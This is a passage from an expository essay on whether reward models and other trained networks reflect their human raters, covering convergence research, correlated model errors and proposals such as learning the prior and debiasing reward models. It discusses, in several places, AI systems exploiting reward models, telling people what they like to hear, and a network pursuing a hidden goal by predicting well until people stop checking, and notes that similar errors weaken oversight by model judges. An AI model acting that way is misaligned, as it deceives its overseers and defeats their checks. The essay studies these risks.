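| | Teacher right | Teacher wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Student gives the same answer | 54 | 28 |
| Student gives the other answer | 6 | 12 |

The teacher is right on 60 questions and the student on 66. Where the student departs from the teacher's labels, it corrects 12 mistakes and makes 6 new ones. It repeats the teacher's other 28 mistakes, and Wentworth concluded that copied errors were the main limit on its accuracy.

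Another commenter objected that the student had not necessarily copied all 28 errors. Some questions are hard for both models, and the student might have got them wrong even with correct labels. Training the same student on correct labels would test this. If it still missed 10 of the 28 questions, the teacher's labels could have caused at most the other 18 errors. The same check would help with human raters wherever better labels are available.

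Larger students also repeated fewer of the teacher's mistakes, the opposite of what one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument. But according to an appendix to the paper, students copied their teacher much more when its errors were easy to predict. Yudkowsky had specified that condition, and human misconceptions may well meet it. So the experiment shows that a student can improve on its supervisor, but not that it will when the supervisor's errors follow a simple pattern.

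Models also disagree with real human labels, including ones they were trained on. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a small reward model that the OpenAssistant project had trained on several datasets, including HH-RLHF, which has 160,800 preference pairs. On 26% of these pairs, the model gave a higher score to the answer the rater had rejected. An earlier version, which had not been trained on HH-RLHF, did so on 43%. Training therefore brought the model closer to the raters overall, but on 8% of pairs the earlier version agreed with the raters and the later one did not.

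Some of these disagreements may be improvements on the human labels. Revel and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo which answer in each pair was more helpful or harmless. It agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where the reward model matched that label both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs where the reward model disagreed with it both times. They attribute part of the disagreement to noisy or ambiguous labels.

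GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model could share a bias that the raters don't have, though, because both models learned from large amounts of human text before anyone trained them on preferences. Until someone judges the disputed pairs without knowing which answer the rater or either model chose, a developer can't tell how many of the reward model's disagreements with the raters are its own errors and how many are the raters' errors.

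## Whether models become alike with more data and scale

Many of the comparisons that found large differences between models used small models, limited feedback or test inputs unlike the training data. A defender of the reflection claim can therefore object that these differences might disappear with enough labels and large enough networks. The gap between the Llama- and Gemma-based reward models did narrow as they learned from more preference pairs.

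### The large-data argument

There is a good mathematical reason to expect this. Suppose 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. If a model predicts that a share p of raters will choose A, its average loss over many raters is:

L(p) = −0.7 · ln p − 0.3 · ln(1 − p)

The loss is 0.69 at p = 0.5, 0.61 at p = 0.7 and 0.76 at p = 0.9, and its lowest point is at exactly 0.7. Nothing in the formula depends on the architecture, so any two networks that reach the lowest loss will both predict 70%. Over a whole dataset, a model's loss exceeds the lowest possible value by:

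extra loss = sum over inputs x of P(x) · KL(q(x), p(x))

P(x) is how often input x occurs, q(x) is the raters' split on it, and p(x) is the split the model predicts. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if q(x) and p(x) match. If two models reduce the extra loss to zero, they make the same predictions on every input that occurs. Those predictions match the raters' choices, including any mistakes that most raters make, so the argument also supports the reflection claim on these inputs.

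To become alike, both models must be flexible enough to represent the raters' choices, and training must succeed. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) gives an example where training did not succeed. Researchers had trained Pythia, an open language model, with nine random seeds on the same data. Two of the runs had sudden jumps in loss, and their final predictions were much further from those of the other runs.

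The models also need enough labels. Real prompts rarely repeat, so a model must estimate the 70% from labels on similar prompts, and which prompts count as similar depends partly on the model. More labels reduce this dependence, because the training data then contains prompts that are closer to each new one.

Models can still differ on rare inputs even when their average loss is very low. Suppose raters split evenly on a kind of question that makes up 1% of the data. One model predicts that 90% of raters will choose A, and another predicts 10%. Each has an extra loss of about 0.51 on these questions, but this adds only 0.005 to its average over the whole dataset. Inputs that never occur have P(x) = 0, so a model's predictions on them don't affect the loss. Silhouettes are an example for a network trained on photos. Reinforcement learning can also lead an assistant to write answers unlike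 any that raters compared, and more labels on the old kinds of answer may not determine how to score the new ones.

### Data against architecture

In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Jesse Hoogland (2025) argued that data matter more than architecture. Answering an audience question, he said that different architectures trained on the same data often develop extremely similar internal representations, whereas training one architecture on totally different datasets produces completely different models. He added that the architecture must be expressive enough and that training must start from suitable weights.

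His comparison is somewhat uneven, because "totally different" datasets are a very large change, while the architectures in such comparisons are often variants of a few successful designs. Hoogland also pointed out that two models can behave identically on the training data but differently once people use them.

The theory he presented helps to explain when more data would prevent this. Singular learning theory describes an idealised learner that weighs how well a solution fits against how complex it is. It prefers solutions with a low free energy, which is roughly:

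F = n · L + λ · ln n

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss, and λ measures complexity, which is lower for a solution that occupies more of the surrounding space of weight settings. Suppose a simple rule has a loss of 0.31 and a λ of 10, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.30 and a λ of 50. The learner selects the simple rule until it has about 43,000 examples, then switches to the more accurate one.

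If two rules have the same loss, however, n · L is the same for both, and the rule with the lower λ has the lower free energy at every dataset size. A rule about colour and a rule about shape have the same loss when the two features always occur together. More examples of the same kind would only widen the difference in free energy. Because λ depends on how a network's weights produce its outputs, two architectures could learn different rules. Hoogland presents the theory as an approximation to real training, so this shows what could happen but doesn't predict what a particular network will do.

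*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022; presented at the ICLR conference in 2023) is the best-known experimental support for the view that data matters more than architecture. The researchers used 1.46 million answers from 5,301 people, who looked at three images at a time and picked the one least like the other two. For each network, they found the two images in each set with the most similar representations and treated the third as the network's choice. Guessing would match people's answers a third of the time, and because people disagree about many of the images, no method could match more than about 67%.

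Networks that were better at classifying ImageNet photos were hardly any better at this task, with a correlation of 0.099. Different architectures trained with the same objective scored about the same, and the number of parameters made no visible difference. But versions of ResNet-50 trained with different objectives scored quite differently.

Networks trained on larger and more varied collections, including photos paired with text, generally agreed more closely with people. This was clearest after the researchers fitted a linear transformation of each network's representations to some of the human answers. The networks trained on the largest collections then matched people on 60–61.5% of new examples. Among those trained on photos with text, results were similar with 400 million images and with 6.6 billion, so the researchers doubt that more data alone would close the remaining gap.

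The study is evidence that architecture does not explain how closely a network's representations match human judgements, but it does not show that different architectures agree with one another. Two networks can each match people on half of the examples and still choose different images from each other on many examples. The training objective did matter, but the developer chooses it, and it is not part of the labels.

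Later studies reached different conclusions about scale. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) used 86 sets of representations to predict people's choices as they learned two new tasks, and found that large models predicted those choices better. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (2024) reports that networks' behaviour continued to become more like primates' as scale increased, while their match to brain activity levelled off. Muttenthaler and colleagues' result about scale may therefore be specific to similarity judgements.

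In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model's loss on one dataset relates to its loss on another. The pretraining data determined this relationship. Changing the model size, the tokenizer or even the architecture, from Llama's transformer to the very different Mamba, generally had little effect. But these are average losses, and two models with the same average can still answer individual questions differently.

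### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as models grow and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if one model learns from images and another from text. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind what people perceive.

The similarity score for two models compares each photo's neighbours, which are the photos a model represents most similarly to it. If each model's list has ten neighbours and four are on both lists, the score for that photo is 0.4. The final score is the average over all photos. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks also had representations more similar to each other's.

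To compare vision with language, Huh and colleagues gave photos from Wikipedia to the vision models and the matching captions to the language models. The better a language model predicted text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. But the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1, and the researchers left open whether this means strong similarity with some noise or major remaining differences.

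"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, and networks favour simple solutions. As in the spam filter example, having fewer possible solutions does not by itself make them agree on new inputs. The argument therefore depends heavily on the third reason, which leads to convergence only if the same solutions are simple for different networks.

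Huh and colleagues also derived convergence mathematically for an idealised world. In that world, a certain kind of learner represents two things as similar according to how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

similarity(a, b) = ln[P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))] + a constant

If two things occur together four times as often as chance, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 1.39. Photos and captions would lead to the same similarities if each event had exactly one of each, because the frequencies would be the same. But real observations lose information. The researchers give the example of the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to convey in a picture.

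One of their predictions is close to the reflection claim. They expect larger models to exaggerate biases in their data less and reproduce them more accurately, provided the data are varied and complete enough. This prediction concerns all of a language model's training data, however, and human feedback is a small part of that data.

### How much of the convergence is real

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that some measures of similarity rise with model size even when two representations are unrelated. Wider layers produce more similarity by chance. Depth also raises the scores, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers and deeper models have more pairs. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, while two 40-layer models have 1,600.

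To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled which inputs belonged together, recalculated the similarity, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Most of the apparent convergence in global measures, which compare the overall arrangement of inputs, then disappeared. Models still became more alike in which inputs were neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

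Even the agreement on neighbours depends on how many inputs the models can choose from. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, point out that the original comparison used only 1,024 pairs of images and captions. In such a small collection, two models may choose the same neighbour of a car because there are few other cars. With 15 million images and captions, the vision model might choose a car in the same pose, while the language model might choose a caption about the same make. When the researchers enlarged the collection to this size, the overlap between one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008.

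They also tested whether newer and stronger language models continued the original trend of becoming more similar to vision models. Similarity levelled off on tests of reasoning and knowledge, but the trend partly continued on two measures closer to predicting ordinary text.

*Back into Plato's Cave* casts less doubt on convergence between models of the same kind, which is the relevant comparison for two image classifiers or two reward models. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. Six language models given detailed captions of ImageNet photos ranked the similarities within each category in much the same way, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. These models learned from different but probably overlapping text, so the result is evidence of convergence but doesn't identify its cause.

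The dispute is still open. *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) argues that the correction for choosing the best layers can remove signs of global convergence. It also attributes at least part of the fall in overlap to the use of a fixed number of neighbours, because the ten nearest neighbours are much closer together in a larger collection. Koepke and colleagues had found that the overlap stayed stable if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, but they took this as evidence that images and text share only a coarse structure.

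### Similar representations and similar behaviour

Two models that agreed perfectly about which inputs are neighbours could still behave differently. A network's last layer turns its representation into an answer, and two last layers can use the same representation differently, as Banerjee and colleagues' ten scoring layers did.

In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026), models with nearly identical representations almost always performed about equally well, but so did many models with quite different representations. Performance in that test meant accuracy, and two models can be similarly accurate while answering individual questions differently. Researchers therefore have to compare models' answers to find out whether models trained on the same labels behave alike, because studies of representations can't settle it.

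### Language models that make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice questions. They looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer:

| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
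|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or had the same base architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers accounted for these factors. On Helm, their statistical model predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies will agree on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong, rising to about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy adds only about five percentage points, while sharing an architecture adds nearly eight.

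Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, CAPA. Error consistency counts two models as agreeing even if they give different wrong answers. CAPA counts them as agreeing only if they give the same answer, and it takes each model's probabilities into account. Both measures correct for chance in the same way.

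Suppose two models each give the right answer an average probability of 60% on questions with four options. If they are independent, they agree on the right answer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and on the same wrong answer with probability 0.4 × 0.4 / 3, or about 0.05, so their expected agreement is about 0.41. If their actual agreement is 0.60, CAPA is (0.60 − 0.41) / (1 − 0.41), or about 0.32.

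The researchers divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models tuned to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that switching to an architecture such as Mamba may not be enough to make models' mistakes more varied.

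Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the test's answer key. Suppose 3% of the official answers are wrong, and good models answer those questions correctly. Per 100 questions, a model that scores 60% has 40 apparent errors, three of which are correct answers. A model that scores 90% has only ten apparent errors, and three of those are correct answers. Two very accurate models could therefore appear to share a larger proportion of their mistakes because the same correct answers are marked wrong for both.

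Shared errors also make voting among models less effective. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a vote among 15 models on legal questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right.

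A model that judges other models can miss mistakes it would make itself. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers to be right, and 67% of a large Llama model's answers. On a multiple-choice version with known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. This is a reason to be cautious about experiments that use one language model to check another's answers.

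### Agreement with one another and with people

If different architectures increasingly give the same answers, architecture matters less to how a model behaves, and the strict form of the reflection claim becomes harder to refute. This agreement doesn't make the error form harder to refute in the same way, because models can agree on mistakes that people don't make, as convolutional networks did on line drawings and images with swapped textures.

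The evidence for language models is less clear, because the wrong answers that models share may also tempt people. Kim and colleagues came closer to comparing models with people. They had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations themselves. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their deviations from the human ratings was about 0.65.

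This suggests that models differ from the human raters in similar ways when rating job applicants, but part of the correlation may come from mistakes in the human ratings. If a person accidentally rates an applicant two points too low, both models will seem to have rated that applicant two points too high. Several independent human ratings of each applicant would reduce this problem.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by models and people. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data barely changed the correlation, which was then 0.78. The paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters from earlier research, but the people and the models may not have faced equally predictable questions.

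None of these language-model studies held the human feedback constant. The models may share mistakes because they learned from similar web pages, from answers written by the same earlier models, or from raters with the same misconceptions. To find out whether the raters are the source, researchers would need the raters' own answers to the same questions.

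## Choosing what the model brings to the labels

Even if models grow more alike, labels still don't determine every answer, and a network's inductive bias determines the rest. A developer who picks a network therefore also picks its bias, often without examining it. Paul Christiano has proposed replacing that bias with human judgement. Other researchers have tried changing the base model, the text it learns from, what gets labelled, or how a reward model learns.

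### Why a network's prior could be a safety problem

A prior is what a learner expects before it sees any data. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a neural network's prior is essentially its inductive bias. Training might favour the rule with the smallest norm, or the one that gradient descent reaches most easily. Christiano argues that neither is close to what a person would believe after studying the same data, so networks start from the wrong prior.

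More data makes the prior matter less overall, but the prior can still matter for kinds of question that few labels cover. Theorists call a prior P universal if, for every prior Q that a computer can calculate, there is a constant c above zero such that P(x) > c · Q(x) for all possible data x. If c is 2^−100, P's total loss can never exceed Q's by more than 100 bits, which is negligible when spread over a million labels. But if only 50 of those labels concern an unusual kind of question, P could give the right answer a probability of only about 25% on each of them, even if Q gave it 100%.

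This might only make networks learn slowly. If safe and dangerous AI systems both used them, neither would have an obvious advantage. Christiano gives two reasons to expect worse. First, nobody can check the answers to some important questions, and it may be simpler for a network to learn what people like to hear than what is true. A system whose goals never depend on such questions would not have this problem, and it could outcompete systems built to help people. Second, a network might acquire an unrelated goal that it can best serve, for a while, by predicting well. Its predictions could then go wrong once people stopped checking them. Christiano considers both problems serious in theory but is unsure how much they matter in practice.

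### Learning the prior from people

Christiano's remedy is to let people judge which background assumptions are plausible. In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with him at OpenAI, explains it with an example about photos of dogs. Every husky in the labelled photos is standing on snow, but some huskies in the new photos are on grass. The labellers know what dogs are but can't name the breeds.

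Two rules fit the labels equally well: "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" and "if the bottom half of the photo is mostly white, it's a husky". A network may well learn the second rule, which people would find absurd even if they had never seen a husky.

The method looks for a set of instructions, Z, that people find plausible and that also leads them to the known labels. People first judge how plausible a candidate Z is before seeing the labelled photos. Then, taking Z as given, they judge how likely each label is for each photo. The two judgements combine into a score:

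score(Z) = ln Prior(Z) + sum over labelled photos of ln P(label | photo, Z)

Suppose there are 100 husky photos, and people following either rule give "husky" a probability of 90% for each one. The photos then contribute −10.5 to both scores. If people give the wolf-like rule a prior probability of one in 100 and the snow rule one in a million, the totals are −15.1 and −24.4, so the wolf-like rule scores much higher.

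A search would involve too many candidates for people to judge, so it uses models trained to imitate both kinds of judgement. Few people can say whether a rule deserves a probability of one in 100 or one in a million, so Barnes suggests asking them which of two candidates is more plausible and fitting a model to their choices, as with a reward model.

Once the search has found the best Z, people use it to label a random sample of the new photos, including huskies on grass. A network trained on those labels then labels the rest. The network doesn't have to generalize from photos on snow to photos on grass, because people have already done so in their labels.

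The human prior favours the sensible rule when both rules fit the labels equally well, but a strange rule can still score higher if it fits better. "Mostly white" is easier to apply than "looks like a wolf", so people following the snow rule might be surer of each label. If they were 99% sure, the snow rule's score would rise to −14.8, just above the other rule's −15.1.

### What stands in the way

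Barnes calls the idea "more of a research proposal than an algorithm", and the main difficulty is deciding what Z should be. Some knowledge is hard to convey in words. To label photos from written instructions, a blind person would have to go through the pixels and do calculations, and nobody knows what instructions would let a person predict how proteins fold.

Z could instead be a neural network with notes explaining its parts, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". Somebody could still label a snow detector as a husky detector, and the note would fit the training photos perfectly. To catch the mistake, people would have to notice that a dog's ears, tail and coat had no effect on the detector. Christiano later expected that Z would need a structure similar to that of an ordinary trained network, and Geoffrey Irving, another AI safety researcher, reached a similar view. *Notes on Learning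 the Prior* suggests that the proposal might then amount to interpretability research, which tries to work out what a trained network has learned.

A large Z is also hard to judge as a whole. If it contains 1,000 independent statements, each 99% likely to be true, the chance that all of them are true is about one in 23,000. Real statements depend on one another, and people can consider only a few at a time, which may not be enough. For example, suppose three statements about a roll of a fair four-sided die are "the result is 1 or 2", "the result is 1 or 3" and "the result is 1 or 4". Any two are both true a quarter of the time, and so are all three. If the last statement is instead "the result is 2 or 3", any two are still both true a quarter of the time, but all three are never true together. Someone who checked only pairs could not tell the two sets of statements apart.

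Even with a perfect Z, some of the model's behaviour would still depend on the network. A commenter on Christiano's proposal pointed out that two architectures trained on people's labels for the new photos would almost certainly still differ on some of them. Christiano had claimed only that people would handle the step from one kind of data to another. He accepted that the resulting classifier could still be fooled by images designed to fool it, and that a failure too rare to appear in the sample might remain. *Notes on Learning the Prior* adds that rewarding a system for generalising as people do doesn't guarantee that it will.

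If the method worked, the model would reflect people more closely, including their misconceptions. A false assumption that most people find plausible would get a high prior too.

### Choosing a base model for its values

Developers can choose between existing base models, and Christian and colleagues conclude that this choice is as much about values as about performance. Developers can make it before they have preference data, because the difference between Llama and Gemma over agency and communion was already visible in the probabilities the models assigned to words. Christian and colleagues' search of the whole shared vocabulary also doesn't require a list of values.

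A developer could run such a search on each candidate base model in about an afternoon and reject any with an unwelcome leaning. But the search covers only one-word answers, and no candidate is neutral, since switching from Llama to Gemma replaces a relative preference for agency with one for communion. The base model with the best values may also make a less accurate reward model.

### Changing the pretraining text

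People who train the base model can change the leaning itself. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment that varied how much text about AI the models saw and how it portrayed AI. The researchers trained models on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality material. For some models, they used a blocklist to remove discussion of AI. For others, they added artificial documents about AI systems behaving well or badly, making up about 1% of the tokens.

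Removing discussion of AI from the training data reduced misaligned answers. Adding documents about well-behaved AI systems reduced them much more, from 45% to 9% on one set of questions, while adding documents about badly behaved ones increased them modestly. So a developer may get further by adding good examples than by finding and deleting every bad one. The result concerns how models act as AI systems, and there's no reason to assume the same documents would change a preference for jargon or long answers.

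Some effects of pretraining are also hard to undo. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered hazardous material out of the pretraining data and then tried to restore the missing abilities by fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, and fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not change their scores on questions related to biological threats. The same Wikipedia fine-tuning weakened safeguards that the researchers had added after pretraining.

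That experiment was about knowledge, which a model can't easily recover if the new data don't contain it either. Preference pairs can, however, teach a value such as communion directly. Both studies also required training a language model from scratch. A company that downloads Llama and collects 50,000 preference pairs can't change the data Llama was pretrained on.

### Collecting labels where models disagree

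Such a company can still choose which answers to show its raters. Suppose a Llama-based reward model predicts that 80% of raters will prefer answer A to answer B, and a Gemma-based one predicts 20%. If a rater chooses A, the loss is 0.22 for the first model and 1.61 for the second, so the label helps to decide between them. If both models had predicted 80%, their losses would have been the same.

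Leike and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2018. They suggested using a reward model's uncertainty, which researchers can estimate from an ensemble, to decide where to ask for feedback. They also recommended collecting feedback while the assistant is still training, because raters who see its latest answers can catch and correct loopholes. In early experiments, systems learned to exploit a reward model that no longer received new labels. Leike and colleagues also suggested training other systems to search for the reward model's weaknesses and having people review what they find, although the extra labels might cost too much.

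They presented these as research directions, not proven remedies. Disagreement can't expose a bias that all the candidates share, such as the bias towards colour in AlexNet and ResNet-50. Some disagreements will be between equally good answers, and labelling those wastes money. The selected pairs may also suit the models used to select them better than whatever base model the company uses next year.

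### Why better data may not be enough

*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) raises a more general objection to relying on data. RLHF, direct preference optimization and fine-tuning on good examples all change the data a model learns from. The data influence which internal structure training produces, and that structure determines how the model behaves on new inputs. Developers control the data and can test the behavior, but understand little of what happens in between.

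The paper argues that training could settle on something simpler than the intended behaviour, even if the dataset is detailed enough to make the intended behaviour the best possible fit, as is usually hoped. It bases this on singular learning theory, in which loss trades off against complexity, so a simple rule can beat a more accurate one until there are enough examples. If the intended behaviour has many exceptions and a crude shortcut handles nearly all the training cases, the intended behaviour may need a very large number of examples to win. Compressing a finished model to run on a phone could make the problem worse, since compression gives up some accuracy for simplicity.

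The paper cites an experiment in which small transformers trained by gradient descent behaved somewhat as the theory predicts, approaching a simpler solution before moving to a more complex one. But the simpler solution generalised, while the more complex one memorised the training tasks, so the simpler solution isn't always worse.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want a science for reading a model's internal structure and predicting how a change in data will alter it. They discuss two objections, the first being that trial and error has worked so far and may continue to work. They answer that steam engines also began with tinkering, but engineers needed thermodynamics once they raised pressures and temperatures far enough to cause fatal accidents. The second objection is that networks may be too complicated to understand in the necessary detail, in which case the effort would be better spent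 on safeguards around them. They concede that this is quite plausible.

### Removing a known tendency from a reward model

A developer can also change how the reward model learns from its data. Leike and colleagues considered its inductive bias crucial, because nobody can train it on every possible answer. Their example was a common network design whose output continues in a straight line far from the training data. If each extra paragraph raises the score by 0.1 in answers of up to five paragraphs, this network might give an answer of 1,000 paragraphs an extra 100 points. They thought reward models might need unusual architectures, activation functions or training procedures to avoid this.

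*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) takes a more direct approach by naming an unwanted tendency and penalising it. The title uses "inductive bias" in a different sense, for features such as length that correlate with the labels. The paper's method, DIR, tries to reduce the mutual information between a reward model's predictions and such a feature. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing helps to predict another, and is zero if it doesn't help.

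For length, a small second network looks at the reward model's internal representations of the two answers in each pair, H, and estimates the probability q that the preferred answer is the longer one. The penalty compares its estimates for the right pairs with its estimates for all pairs:

penalty = average over i of [ln q(bᵢ | Hᵢ) − average over j of ln q(bⱼ | Hᵢ)]

In this formula, bᵢ records whether the preferred answer in pair i is longer. If H contains no information about length, the two terms cancel on average. If the small network assigns 90% probability to the right answer for every pair, and the preferred answer is longer in half the pairs, the penalty is about 1.1. The reward model's total loss is its usual loss plus λ times the penalty, where λ sets how much the penalty counts. The paper prints the penalty with the opposite sign, which looks like a mistake because it would encourage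 the model to track length. The two networks train in turn, so the small one keeps learning to predict length from whatever information remains in H.

Li and colleagues tested the method on reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B:

| Tendency | Measure | Standard training | With DIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Correlation between score and length | 0.533 | 0.468 |
| Bold text | How often the bold version wins | 89.0% | 51.2% |
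| Lists | How often the list version wins | 92.5% | 52.0% |
| Flattery | Accuracy when the worse answer flatters | 82.6% | 88.6% |

The impressive results for bold text and lists involve tendencies that the researchers had planted. They added pairs in which the formatted version wrongly won, equal to about 2% of the data. Leaving those pairs out worked just as well on formatting but lowered accuracy elsewhere. DIR lowered accuracy on one part of RewardBench from 98.3% to 93.0% and raised it on the other three. The test of flattery was also narrow, since it used only the words "Yes, you are right" at the start of an answer.

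Most of the correlation remained for length, which is the more realistic case. In the Skywork training data, the preferred answers were on average 84 tokens shorter than the rejected ones, yet the standard model still gave longer answers higher scores. This looks like an error that the model added. But a few very long rejected answers could account for the average, and longer answers in the test may sometimes have deserved their higher scores.

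Assistants trained with the debiased reward model wrote shorter answers, averaging 679 tokens compared with 754 for the baseline. Their average score on nine tests rose from 62.8 to 66.2. About three-quarters of that gain came from one trivia test, and scores on a reading test fell.

Removing several tendencies at once also weakens the effect on each. Accuracy on the flattering answers was 84.4% when the researchers penalised both length and flattery, compared with 88.6% when they penalised flattery alone. DIR can only remove a tendency that developers have identified and can label in every pair, so it would not remove a preference for freedom over love unless they already knew to look for it.

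### Who answers for the difference

A developer who penalises length is also deciding that raters didn't really want longer answers, or shouldn't get them, even if their labels favoured length. It is therefore hard to attribute the finished model's behaviour to the raters alone.

Suppose a company builds a careers assistant on Llama. Its raters compare answers for accuracy and politeness, but never compare advice to move abroad with advice to stay near family. If the assistant keeps recommending the move, little of that behavior can be attributed to the raters, because they expressed no view on it. If the model had amplified a slight preference in their labels, only the slight preference would be attributable to them, and the company would have to explain the rest. If the model had simply inherited a strong preference, much more would be attributable to the raters, though the company still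 hired them and wrote their instructions.

Christian and colleagues treat the choice of base model as a choice of values, which places part of the responsibility on the company. LeCun similarly remarks that anyone who builds on a pretrained model takes over its biases. But a developer can't always foresee what it is taking over. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues stress that two networks can pass the same tests and behave differently later, and they quote the statistician Sumio Watanabe's warning that even inspecting a network's parameters won't show whether it has learned what its designer intended. This excuses a company more when a tendency is unknown than when researchers have already published evidence of it.

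Only the makers of the base model can change its pretraining text. Christian and colleagues say their results underscore how important safety work is at that stage, and *Alignment Pretraining* suggests that leading developers should deliberately include examples of AI systems behaving safely. But Llama's makers didn't know that a company would build a careers assistant with it, and a leaning towards freedom isn't a defect in every product. They could reasonably say that the company should have tested for that leaning.

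Leike and colleagues set aside the question of whose preferences a system should follow. They said their approach would work with any user's preferences, given enough feedback. On that view, people supply the values and the developer supplies a method for learning them. But when feedback is limited, some of the values also come from the base model.

Experiments also can't always divide the responsibility into shares. Suppose the careers assistant gives bad advice 40% of the time, and that a different base model, different labels, or both together would each bring this down to 10%. Since either change alone is enough, the company and its raters could each truthfully say that changing the other's part would have achieved the same reduction. The experiment would show which changes work, but people would still have to decide who should have made them.
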